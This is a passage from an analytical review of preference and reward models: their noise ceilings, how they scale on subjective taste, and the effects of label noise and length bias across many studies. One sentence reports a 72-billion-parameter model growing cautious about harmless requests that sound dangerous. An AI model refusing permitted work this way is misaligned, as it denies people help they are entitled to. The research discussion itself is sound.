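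*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this by training models of several sizes on 300,000 comparisons, once with clean labels and once with 33.6 per cent of the labels flipped, keeping everything else the same. The scaling trend kept the same mathematical form with the noisy labels, but the results fitted it slightly less well. The researchers suspect that the models needed more examples before the noise averaged out.

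Noisy training data alone should slow a model's improvement but shouldn't normally stop it. A low ceiling on test scores can stop measured improvement completely, even if the model is still learning.

That experiment generated its noise with the Bradley–Terry formula, which flips labels at random, mostly on close pairs. Real errors can be more systematic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that complex or ambiguous questions produce more disagreement, and that preference models tend to memorise the mistaken patterns in noisy data. For example, if annotators tire near the end of long replies and pick whichever has a neat summary, more labels of this kind will only strengthen the model's bias towards summaries.

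Theoretical results on errors that depend on the item are somewhat reassuring. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) includes a case in which labels are more likely to be wrong near the boundary between good and bad answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) sums up this work as showing that moderate noise needn't prevent learning if the data are well structured. It is harder to say whether real preference data are structured well enough.

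Differences in personal taste among the people who label the training data don't cancel out as random errors do. If 60 per cent of people prefer a plain poem and 40 per cent an ornate one, even a model with unlimited data will choose the plain poem for everyone and disappoint the 40 per cent.

### A ceiling belongs to a test, not to a field

The 70 per cent shared-taste ceiling for wine in the table above applies only to wines that differ about as much as those in Ashton's studies. Suppose two wines differ by one standard deviation in how much judges in general like them. Ashton's averages imply that a randomly chosen judge would prefer the more popular wine about 69 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 55 per cent for wines a quarter of a standard deviation apart and rises to 94 per cent for wines three standard deviations apart. The organisers of a test could therefore produce almost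 any ceiling by choosing which pairs to include.

The Chopin jurors' consensus of about 0.60 gives a shared-taste ceiling of 78 per cent for the first stage of the competition. If the finalists' true quality varied half as much, the ceiling for them would be about 67 per cent.

Researchers routinely make choices like this, often for good reasons. If Leder and colleagues had not deliberately picked a varied set of paintings, the shared-taste ceiling would be below 64 per cent. Lv and colleagues removed weak reports but kept close pairs, which they considered more useful for training, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested only on strong preferences. We would learn very little from comparing two preference models' scores on tests this different.

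The narrower range doesn't always make a large difference. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* examined how well supervisors agree about the same employees. In research, restricted range explained about 13 per cent of the reduction in their agreement when supervisors answered several questions, and about 2 per cent when they answered one. It explained none of the reduction in ratings that employers used for real decisions. A low correlation on similar items may therefore have another cause.

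The ceiling also depends on who the judges are. In one collection Higashi analysed, people's preferences ranged from abstract to figurative art, and 28 per cent of them leaned the opposite way from the group as a whole. A perfect model of the group's taste would often mispredict which picture these people prefer. This minority was much smaller when different people rated the same artworks. So even a carefully measured ceiling for one set of artworks may not apply to another audience.

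### When everyone has the same bias

The ceiling measures how predictable verdicts are, not whether they are good. For example, half of the apparent shared taste in a set of wine scores could come from a flattering label that all the judges can see.

With Ashton's consensus of 0.34, the label would then account for 17 per cent of the variation in scores. A model given only the label would correlate with a judge's scores at √0.17, or 0.41, and predict about 64 per cent of the judge's choices. The ceiling for shared taste is 70 per cent, so the model would seem to have learned most of the judges' shared taste in wine, even though it had no information about how the wine tasted.

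Long replies may play the same role for preference models. If annotators consistently favour length, a model can approach the ceiling by counting words, and retesting the annotators won't reveal the problem. To detect it, researchers have to remove the suspect feature from the test and check whether the model still scores as well.

*Beyond Correctness* did this for writing, using 1,800 matched pairs. Standard preference models, which score 95 per cent on a popular test of mostly objective qualities, scored close to chance on these pairs. Matching must also have made some of the pairs closer, which could have lowered the ceiling. But a model that reasoned before judging reached 81.8 per cent, and no model can beat the ceiling except by luck, so the ceiling on these pairs must be at least about 80 per cent, far above what the standard models scored.

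## What stays flat when preference models grow?

Wang and colleagues saw no gain on subjective preferences as their models grew, and a low noise ceiling could explain this. But the flat curves measure something narrower than taste, and in other results from the same paper, larger models predicted people's choices somewhat better.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, first trained a model on 800,000 pairs of answers from each of StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. StackExchange votes were the best guide to preferences elsewhere, so the team trained its main models, of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, only on StackExchange pairs, and showed each model every pair once.

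They measured test loss on 12 sets of pairs from other sources, which they sorted into three groups:

| Group | What the model has to do | Test loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Reject replies that look good but contain planted errors, miss the point or leave something out | Fell at every model size |
| Objective (6 sets) | Pick the correct answer in coding, mathematics, general knowledge, science or following instructions | Fell on all six at 72 billion parameters, on some at 7 billion and on none at 1.5 billion |
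| Subjective (3 sets) | Pick the reply that somebody preferred | Soon levelled off or rose at every model size |

On the adversarial sets, the loss followed a power law, with each doubling of the training data cutting it by about the same proportion. On the subjective sets, the smallest model's losses differed clearly from the others', but the 7 and 72 billion parameter models did about equally well.

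The three subjective sets come from very different labellers. One contains choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots with little supervision. In the second, HelpSteer2, several trained annotators rated each reply under written guidelines. The third consists mainly of GPT-4's judgments about which reply is more helpful, with some checking by people, so a flat line on that set is weak evidence about human taste.

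The other two sets don't measure only taste either. HelpSteer2's ratings of helpfulness correlate closely with its ratings of correctness. Wang and colleagues also print a case from Chatbot Arena in which a user preferred an invalid proof of a false statement to a reply that correctly disproved it. They picked the example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but a model that gets better at mathematics will get worse at predicting that user's choice.

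### Why a loss can rise

None of the models had trained on data like the test sets. Their accuracy on new StackExchange pairs kept improving with both size and training, but what they were learning about preferences no longer helped them predict what Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2 annotators or GPT-4 would choose. This would happen if StackExchange users' preferences differed from those of the test sets' judges, or if the test sets had a low noise ceiling, which would not affect the StackExchange pairs.

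A ceiling can't explain why some of the losses rose. When a model has learned all it can, its loss should level off. If the loss goes up, the model must be giving lower probabilities to the replies people chose, on at least some pairs.

It can do that by becoming overconfident, without changing any of its picks. More training on StackExchange could have this effect if the model becomes surer of its judgements there and is then just as sure about chatbot replies, where it is wrong more often.

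Or the model may have learned something that the test labellers disagree with, so that its picks get worse too.

Losses also rose on some tests that don't measure taste. The 7-billion-parameter model's loss rose on a coding test and a set of difficult science questions, both of which have right answers. The largest model's loss rose on one of the safety tests, and Wang and colleagues attribute this rise to growing caution about harmless requests that sound dangerous.

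### Long answers and short ones

Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the test labellers differ in how they judge length, and they have good evidence for this. They divided new StackExchange pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Early in training, the model was already right on 82 per cent of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57 per cent of the others. The first figure then hardly changed, while the second climbed steadily. Much of what the model learned from millions of further votes was therefore how to recognise when a shorter answer is better, which won't help it predict the choices of people who nearly always pick the longer one.

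To see how much this mattered, they adjusted the test for style. They combined the model's score for each reply with the reply's length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages, using the weights that best fitted the test labels. The adjustment accounts for any preference the labellers have about length, so a model isn't penalised for ignoring it.

After this adjustment, the 72 billion parameter model did better than the 7 billion one on the two sets labelled by humans, but slightly worse on the one labelled by GPT-4. So size did help with subjective preferences, and the labellers' taste for length had hidden the benefit. More training data still brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues call this an open question.

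Overconfidence probably doesn't explain the flat loss, because the adjustment also rescales the model's scores to fit the test labels, which corrects a model that is too confident overall. Length doesn't fully explain it either. On HelpSteer2, the loss didn't fall with more data and the adjustment made little difference, so a disagreement about length or formatting wasn't what kept the model from improving there.

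Another experiment shows how much an apparent limit can depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues had a chatbot write 256 replies to each question, used their preference models to choose the best, and scored the choices on two benchmarks that use an AI judge. Arena Hard's judge has instructions to value concise answers, and the largest model's choices kept improving until it had trained on about 10 million pairs. AlpacaEval's judge has instructions only to pick the best answer from a human perspective, and the same model's choices were best after 0.6 million pairs, about a sixteenth as many. The judges' instructions differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole difference to concision.

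There may also be a simpler reason why more votes didn't help. When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on StackExchange's mathematics board, it correctly predicted Chatbot Arena choices 62.9 per cent of the time, against 62.8 per cent for a model trained on the whole site. Few people ask a chatbot for the same things they ask mathematicians, so probably only a general sense of whether an answer is clear, correct and careful carried over. A model could learn that from a modest number of votes, and the next ten million would then teach it little about chatbot replies. In that case, forum votes would just lack information about most of what separates two decent replies, and forum voters and chatbot users needn't want opposite things.

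Noisy votes don't seem to have been the main obstacle. Models trained on pairs with the narrowest vote margins correctly predicted Chatbot Arena choices 63.1 per cent of the time, and those trained on the widest margins 62.5 per cent. If noise were the main obstacle, the wide-margin pairs ought to have made better training data, because a lead of eleven votes is presumably a more reliable sign of quality than a lead of one or two.

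### Accuracy after further training

The flat curves all come from models trained on forum votes alone. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models, which means giving them a further round of training, on three collections of preferences between chatbot replies. For comparison they fine-tuned the same base models without any forum votes first. These comparison models give the cleanest view of what size does for subjective accuracy:

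| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot Arena, 7B | Chatbot Arena, 72B | Objective sets, 7B | Objective sets, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) | 63.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 63.2% | 65.1% | 68.1% | 72.2% |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 66.2% | 68.1% | 72.4% | 78.1% |

The objective columns show average scores on eight sets of pairs that have right answers. All the figures are adjusted for style. Without the adjustment, the larger model's advantage on Chatbot Arena almost disappears with HelpSteer2 (62.1 against 62.2 per cent) but stays at about two points with RLHFlow.

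Subjective accuracy rose with model size in all three cases, but only by 1.5 to 2 points for ten times the parameters, while accuracy on the objective sets rose by about 4 points on average.

The gains behind that average vary widely. With RLHFlow, the larger model gained 11 points on one set of mathematics problems and 0.4 on another. With HelpSteer2, it did slightly worse than the smaller model on one coding set. On a test of following instructions, where a program can check the replies, the gains were about as small as those on Chatbot Arena. The mathematics, coding and instruction tests should not have noise ceilings far below 100 per cent, so a small gain from size is poor evidence that a model has reached a noise ceiling.

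Noisy labels also shrink every gain. Suppose a label matches the generally preferred reply with probability *q*, and a model picks that reply with probability *a*. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers', then:

measured accuracy = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

Each extra point of *a* adds only 2*q* − 1 points to the measured accuracy. Anthropic's researchers and annotators agreed 63 per cent of the time, which implies a *q* of about 0.75 if all pairs are equally difficult. If Chatbot Arena's users are about as consistent, a real improvement of four points would raise measured accuracy by about two, close to the observed gain. We don't know how consistent those users are, or whether the larger model improved equally on both kinds of task. But the smaller gain doesn't by itself mean that size helps less with taste.

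Starting from the model trained on forum votes also helped, raising accuracy on Chatbot Arena by 0.6 to 1.9 points in all six comparisons. The forum votes had therefore taught the models something useful about chatbot users' preferences, even though training on more votes hadn't lowered the test loss. Most of the benefit came from the first 5 million pairs. After that, the subjective scores fluctuated too much to show a steady trend, although the models with more forum training generally ended up ahead.

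The highest accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 68.9 per cent, from the largest model with both forum votes and RLHFlow. That is a little above the 66 per cent where Prolific's predictors levelled off in HUMAINE, but the two tests contain different pairs, and the style adjustment uses some information from the test labels.

### The slope was shallow in 2022

Small gains from size are nothing new. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained preference models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The work was done at Anthropic, and the labels were crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful of two replies. Accuracy roughly followed this formula, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of comparisons:

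accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(*P* / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(*D* / 80,000)

Bai and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, ten times the parameters adds 1.6 percentage points and ten times the data adds 3.5. If it is base 10, the gains are 0.7 and 1.5 points.

Even on the more generous reading, raising accuracy by five points would take about 28 times as much data or about 1,300 times as many parameters. A formula like this can't hold forever, since it would eventually exceed any limit on accuracy, but Bai and colleagues saw accuracy rise slowly without levelling off over the range they tested.

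The natural-logarithm version predicts a gain of 1.6 points between 7 and 72 billion parameters, very close to the gains on Chatbot Arena three years later. For data, it predicts a gain of about seven points from HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs to RLHFlow's 800,000, but the actual gain was only three, as the base-10 version predicts. The newer datasets differ in source and quality as well as size, so this comparison can't settle which base is right. UltraFeedback has fourteen times as many pairs as HelpSteer2 but did no better on Chatbot Arena.

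At an early stage, about 20 prolific crowdworkers supplied most of the comparisons from one of the two hiring platforms, so the preference model could have learned their particular habits. This may partly explain why it predicted crowdworkers' choices better than Anthropic's own researchers did. The dataset also left out the crowdworkers' weakest preferences, which may also have helped.

The formula also applies only to helpfulness. On a dataset of preferences between summaries, accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues couldn't fit a simple trend. They also found that accuracy fell when both replies in a pair were good. This could be because good replies are harder to tell apart, because the training data contain few of them, or because two high-scoring replies are usually close in quality. As chatbots improve, more of the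 pairs people compare will consist of two good replies, so a preference model's accuracy on new pairs could stay the same even as the model improves.

### Pooled verdicts behave differently

Studies since 2025 have narrowed the scope of the flat result but have not overturned it. They define preferences differently from *WorldPM*. Larger models improve most clearly when the label combines many people's judgments and the training and test labels are of the same kind.

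The best example concerns research papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to read the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, and to say which had received more citations. They built about 720,000 such pairs, using only papers whose citation counts differed substantially. Accuracy rose with training data, and it rose with size within one family of models:

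| Parameters | Papers from the training period | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 61.9% | 66.3% |
| 3 billion | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| 7 billion | 76.6% | 68.8% |
| 14 billion | 79.9% | 72.5% |
| 32 billion | 81.5% | 73.9% |

Tong and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders. Guessing at random would score 25 per cent, and always picking the first paper would score zero. Some of the smallest models' weakness may therefore come from favouring one position. Scores also depend on more than size. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached only 57.9 per cent after the same kind of training, below the smallest Qwen model in the table.

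Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's idea of a joint verdict to argue that this is taste. A citation count does combine the decisions of many informed readers, but it also reflects fashion, fame and how many people work on a subject. They tried to rule out some of these influences by comparing papers linked to the same academic or on similar topics, and training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points. The models trained on citations also became better at predicting reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference, so they had learned something beyond one community's citing habits, though reviewers and citing authors may well share the same fashions.

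A pooled label with a wide margin has a much higher noise ceiling than one person's choice between two chatbot replies, so these results don't contradict the flat curves on subjective preferences. But they make it hard to argue that larger models can't learn evaluative judgement as such.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit. It picked the story with more votes in 79 per cent of new pairs. The dataset's makers had filtered the pairs by vote margin, length and time of posting, which removes many pairs with close votes and some of the advantage of being posted first. But Reddit users can still see what others have liked, so some of the votes the model predicts may have gone to stories because they were already popular.

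### When a model supplies the labels

Raychev and colleagues then tested whether larger judges were better for training story-writing models. They used their 32 billion parameter model to relabel pairs of stories, trained smaller judges on those labels, and used each judge to train a writer. Larger judges generally produced better writers. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, each doubling in judge size went with a gain of about 136 Elo points for the writer, enough to win 69 per cent of comparisons against the writer trained with the smaller judge.

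But the 32 billion parameter model also picked the winners of those comparisons, and no readers rated the stories. In one run, 94 per cent of the stories from the best-rated version of the writer began with the same line, which few readers would consider a sign of good taste.

The experiment is still informative about size because its labels came from a single fixed model, which removes both differences in taste between annotators and the day-to-day inconsistency of a tired one. Under these conditions, larger judges kept helping, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also took its labels from a large preference model and found that one curve described the gains for models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Both results fit the idea that human inconsistency flattens the trend, but they fit equally well with the idea that a language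 model's preferences are easier for another language model to imitate.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports an even smoother trend, with loss falling as a power law as model size and computing power grew. But its models were learning to tell whether two texts came from the same AI system, which is a question with a right answer. The trend therefore shows that models trained to score text can scale well, but not whether they would do so when trained on human preferences.

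### Images and matched writing

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among judges of pictures and video with 1 to 26 billion parameters, larger ones judged better and led to better images. In its example instructions, the judge is told to check whether the picture contains the right objects, spells any text correctly and matches the requested style and setting. These checks are closer to the adversarial and objective tests in *WorldPM* than to asking which picture somebody would hang on a wall.

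How a judge works can matter more than its size. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasons before scoring an image. Its judgments matched people's more often than those of any open-source model that gives only a score, and nearly as often as those of much larger commercial models.

*Beyond Correctness* makes the strongest claim that size doesn't help with taste in writing. It reports that a standard preference model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion on matched pairs of creative texts. The larger model's English scores are probably a copying error, because they are identical in all eight genres to those of an unrelated model with 7 billion parameters. The Chinese scores do support the claim, with 51.2 per cent for the larger model and 52.0 for the smaller. But the two models were built on different base models,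 so we can't isolate the effect of size.

By contrast, when one of the judges that reason before scoring grew from 7 to 14 billion parameters, its accuracy rose from 56.8 to 62.5 per cent in English and from 50.3 to 62.6 per cent in Chinese. A different reasoning judge with 7 billion parameters scored higher than either size, at 81.8 per cent in English. The paper's claim of a 30-point advantage for reasoning is based on this score, the highest of three. Their average in English was 67 per cent, so reasoning alone doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

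*Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) found something closer to a plateau when it tested whether language models agree with people about which statements need a citation. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters did no better than chance, and one with 70 billion agreed with people 61.6 per cent of the time. The other large models, including GPT-5 and Claude, all scored between 61 and 63 per cent. The paper treats this as a shortcoming of the models, which had no special training for the task. But models from several developers scored nearly the same, so the labels are worth checking too, and the quickest way would be to have the same people label the statements again.

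## Can a weak signal be told apart from a weak model?

There are four possible reasons why a preference model might predict people's choices badly, and they lead to different results when researchers change one part of the experiment. This table shows what we would expect if only one of them applied:

| What researchers change | Tastes differ | Verdicts are inconsistent | Model is weak | Training and test preferences differ |
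|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add raters per item and test on the majority's choice | Score rises | Score rises | Little change | Little change |
| Ask the same rater again | Mostly the same answers | Many changed answers | Mostly the same answers | Mostly the same answers |
| Tell the model who is judging | Large gain | Little gain | Little gain | Some gain, if it reveals which group the judge belongs to |
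| Train on the same kind of labels as the test | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain |
| Score only pairs on which raters agree | Score rises | Score rises | Score stays low | Score stays low |
| Use a better model | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain | Gain on the training source, little on the test |

We can learn more from a gain in score than from the lack of one. If a new model scores ten points higher on the same labels, there were at least ten points left to learn. If a larger model scores no higher, it may have reached the noise ceiling, or it may be missing the same patterns as the smaller one.

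### Ten designers and four image generators

The graphic design dataset in *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows several of these tests at once. Ten professional designers compared posters, logos, flyers and similar work by four image generators. Five judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other five judged overall preference and how well each design followed its brief in colour, layout and text. For each criterion, the five designers judging it worked through 80 briefs, comparing the four designs two at a time without knowing which generator had made them.

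On every criterion, the designers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Judging by the vote counts, two designers picked the same design about 58 per cent of the time. They agreed most about whether the requested text appeared correctly (61 per cent) and least about colour harmony (55 per cent).

Zhu and colleagues compared the designers' agreement with that of other groups using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The designers averaged 0.15, people ranking sushi 0.14, people rating films 0.22, and people comparing the best AI-generated images in an older, photo-style dataset 0.30.

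To find out what kind of disagreement this was, Zhu and colleagues looked for voting cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Five random rankings of four designs produce a cycle about 21 per cent of the time, but the designers' votes produced one only 6 to 15 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion. The researchers conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking with noisy votes, and aren't split into camps with different tastes.

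I don't think the cycles can show that. If three designers share one taste and two share another, the three win every vote and no cycle appears. Five people with completely different but steady tastes would produce as many cycles as five people who rank designs at random. A retest could separate individual taste from noise, but no designer judged the same pair twice.

Each designer seems to have followed a definite order within a sitting. None of them preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, whereas someone tossing a coin for each of the six comparisons would produce at least one such circle 62.5 per cent of the time. This order is uncertain, though, because designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, which may have removed some contradictions. They might also have settled on a different order a week later.

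### A flat line that wasn't a ceiling

Zhu and colleagues tested how often nine existing models picked the design that most of the five designers preferred. The scores ranged from 49.9 to 54.3 per cent. Three models from the Qwen3-VL family, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, scored 53.0, 53.9 and 53.6 per cent respectively.

The researchers then trained a small network on the designers' choices, using an existing 2-billion-parameter model to process the briefs and images. The network reached 61.1 per cent on pairs held out from training, so the labels contained signal that the larger models had missed, and the flat line just below 55 per cent was not a noise ceiling.

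In the table's terms, this suggests a mismatch in preferences. The best existing model had learned from more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, but a few thousand comparisons of the right kind were more useful. The images in the larger set were mostly photo-style, and the people comparing them weren't these designers.

Size did change how the Qwen models behaved. Zhu and colleagues showed them every pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as half right. The smallest model contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times for 78 per cent of pairs, and the largest for 46 per cent. The largest model's consistent verdicts were right only about 57 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for the smallest, probably because they included harder pairs. Its greater consistency and lower accuracy on those verdicts offset each other, so the two models'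 overall scores were about the same.

### Testing the stated ceiling

Zhu and colleagues compare their trained model's 61.1 per cent with a ceiling of 74.1 per cent. They describe this ceiling as how often one designer matches the majority of the other four, but their formula calculates the share of all five designers who voted with the majority. Each designer's own vote therefore counts toward the result they are supposed to predict.

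Five people tossing coins would score 68.75 per cent on this formula, even though nobody could predict their majority more than half the time. (The paper prints 62.5 per cent for random raters, but that is only the share of their votes that would split 3–2.)

We can correct the figure by removing each designer's own vote. In a 3–2 split, removing one of the three leaves a 2–2 tie, which counts as half right, and removing one of the two leaves a 3–1 majority against that designer.

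| Vote | Share of pairs | Match rate by the published formula | Match rate with the designer's own vote removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% |

By the corrected method, coin-tossers score exactly 50 per cent, as they should. A sixth designer, matched against all five others, would score about 61 or 62 per cent, slightly better than 60.2. The trained model therefore predicted the panel about as well as another professional designer would.

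A perfect predictor of shared taste can beat any single judge, so that isn't the ceiling either. If we assume some pairs are closer than others, with a smooth spread that reproduces the observed votes, a perfect predictor would match the majority about 76 per cent of the time. The published 74.1 per cent is close to this only by coincidence, and the same formula would set the ceiling far too high for a panel that agreed less.

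The signal and the model are both weak. Noise and differences in taste make about 24 points unattainable, and the model misses another 15 that it could in principle learn.

The results for the unanimous pairs support the same conclusion. On the same assumptions, a sixth designer would agree with the panel on about 74 per cent of these pairs and a perfect predictor on about 95 per cent. The trained model matched the panel on 65 per cent. These pairs have the cleanest labels in the dataset, so the main problem there must be the model or the small amount of training data, drawn from only 4,320 pairs.

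The 61.1 per cent may be slightly too high. Zhu and colleagues tried several designs, and the best one processed both images together instead of scoring each separately, which raised accuracy from 58.3 per cent. Some of that improvement could be luck, because nearly all of it came on 3–2 votes, where the labels are noisiest, while accuracy on unanimous pairs fell a little.

### What happens when everybody agrees

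*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes TasteBench, a test that shows the drawback of dropping contested pairs when their labels are noisy. TasteBench consists of 250 pairs of visual designs, brand identities, books and technical work. Three experts chose the better item in each pair, and they were unanimous on 247.

The researchers kept only pairs with at least 60 per cent agreement. When three people choose between two options, at least two always agree, so this rule could not remove any pairs. The experts agreed because the pairs were easy. Each pair set a good item against a bad one, and the experts chose the item the builders intended to be better in all 225 pairs that the researchers checked.

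Wu, Zeng and colleagues tested five models, all of which scored 100 per cent on brands, books and technical work, and 84 to 91 per cent on visual design. They advise treating a category in which every model gets full marks as unmeasured rather than solved. They also found that the better item came first in 95.6 per cent of the original pairs, and that a rule using only clues in the file names would have scored 91.2 per cent. They shuffled the order before testing the models, so position can't explain the perfect scores.

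Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.8 per cent on TasteBench (83.8 per cent on the visual pairs) but 53.9 per cent on the designers' majority votes. Either score alone would be a badly misleading measure of the model's knowledge of design.

Keeping only the pairs people agree on raises the noise ceiling, so remaining errors are easier to attribute to the model. But it also removes close calls between good and very good work, as well as the pairs on which people consistently disagree, which are the evidence for private taste. It seems better to keep the contested pairs and report accuracy separately for each level of agreement, as Zhu and colleagues did.

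### Can models learn from noisy labels?

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measured the quality of the best answer that each trained model could help pick from up to 8,192 candidates. Whether the training labels were clean or noisy, the gain in quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The square root of the logarithm grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies it by only 1.4. A model on such a curve could seem to have stopped learning when it hadn't.

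In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu swapped labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained two models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. With 10 per cent of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. With 30 per cent swapped, its accuracy was still above 61 per cent.

The average lead that a model gave to the preferred answer shrank much faster. It halved in the smaller model when 16 per cent of the labels were swapped, and in the larger model at 33 per cent. Wu considers this serious damage that ordinary accuracy tests miss.

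A good model should give smaller leads when its labels are noisier. Suppose people prefer one answer 90 per cent of the time, a lead of 2.2 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. If 16 per cent of the labels are swapped, they favour that answer only 77 per cent of the time, and the correct lead falls to 1.2 points. Most of the shrinkage could therefore be accurate calibration. Halving every lead also leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

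The noise also damaged the smaller model, which increasingly scored answers by their length as the noise grew. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, which left them with no information. A model may rely on superficial features when it has little else to learn from.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the clearest winners did limited harm, but swapping them on the closest 30 per cent nearly destroyed the signal. Wu points out that people's real inconsistencies probably fall mostly on close pairs. But this test is harsher than reality, because someone who can't decide between two answers will still pick the better one about half the time. Wu reversed every close pair, which taught the models a consistent but wrong rule.

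The dataset's existing labels were noisy too. The 50 people in Wu's choice-blindness study agreed with them only 56.1 per cent of the time.

Training on single labels can cause a different problem, because it treats split decisions as settled. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A preference model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the question had one right answer, but at only 0.57 when several answers were valid. Part of that gap may arise because the estimates are closer to an even split when several answers are valid, which leaves less variation to predict.

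The researchers then had a language model cast ten simulated votes on each training pair, and trained the preference model to give the preferred answer a bigger lead when the votes were lopsided. The correlation rose to 0.63 for questions with several valid answers and hardly changed for the others. The test labels were the same as before, so at least some of the shortfall seems to have come from the training method. The improvement could also be partly due to chance, since there were 106 test pairs for questions with several valid answers.

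### Which models can judge writing?

The clearest signs that a better model helps come from creative writing, but it is hard to say what makes a model better. The two reasoning judges of equal size in *Beyond Correctness* scored 25 points apart in English, so the difference must come from their base models or their training.

Fourteen general-purpose chatbots and reasoning models averaged 53.9 per cent on the same benchmark. Doubao 1.5 Pro did best in English, scoring 68.7 per cent without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, Claude 4 Opus scored 61.0 per cent and OpenAI's o3 only 48.1 per cent.

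In *LitBench*, which takes its labels from votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, trained models reached 78 per cent accuracy when they gave a verdict directly, but 72 per cent when they wrote out their reasons first. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which covers long answers in general, found that most of the top models only output a score, although models that write out a judgement did much better on mathematics. There is no good evidence that a model needs to reason in words to judge taste.

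Training on the right labels helped more reliably. The best untrained judge in *LitBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73 per cent of the time, five points below much smaller models that had trained on other stories from the forum. Among models that named the better story directly, size made no significant difference from about 1 billion parameters upwards. Models that reasoned first improved steadily with size, but only to 74 per cent.

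Another result in *LitBench* shows how a plateau can come from the way researchers select labels. The training set had 43,827 pairs, matched for length and chosen so that the winning story was posted later and had less time to collect votes. When the researchers trained versions of a small model on less strictly selected sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, accuracy levelled off at about 65 to 70 per cent. More of the same data wouldn't have raised it, and one version had mostly learned to choose the longer story. The test votes hadn't changed, so the limit came from the training data.

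The trained model did much worse with new readers. The researchers generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and had 46 people compare the story the model ranked highest for a prompt with the one it ranked lowest. The readers preferred the higher-ranked story 57 per cent of the time and the other 41 per cent. The score could have been lower because these readers differed from the forum's voters, because AI wrote the stories, or because each choice was one person's instead of a pooled vote. Since 10 to 13 people judged each pair, the researchers could work out how much the readers agreed with one another, which would help to narrow down the cause.

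Scores well below 50 per cent are also informative. Thirteen of the 14 general-purpose models scored below chance on English scripts in *Beyond Correctness*, and three of them agreed with the annotators only 17.4 per cent of the time. A standard preference model with 7 billion parameters scored 78.3 per cent on the same scripts.

Random noise pulls a model's score towards 50 per cent and can push it far below that only by luck. The three models seem to have consistently chosen the scripts that the annotators liked less, and reversing their choices would have given 83 per cent accuracy. The percentages imply a sample of only 23 pairs, and a benchmark with many genres and models will produce some extreme results by chance. But if the pattern holds up, the labels were predictable and the models' preferences differed from the annotators'.

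### Does it help to know the judge?

*PEBS* (2026) points out that a preference model trained on pooled labels may fit an average person who doesn't exist. Information about the judge improved predictions in Peng and colleagues' study of app screens. In Higashi's experiments, it helped more with art than with faces.

Some newer papers report large gains. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best preference models picked the right answer 70 to 75 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the user. A model that was given the user's criteria reached 98 to 99 per cent. The paper attributes the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that can't be guessed from the answers alone.

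Scores that high are too high for the labels to contain much occasion noise, so these labels can't closely resemble the choices of real people, who contradict themselves. The result shows that a model can apply a person's criteria once somebody has written them down, but not that the person would choose by those criteria or make the same choice next week.

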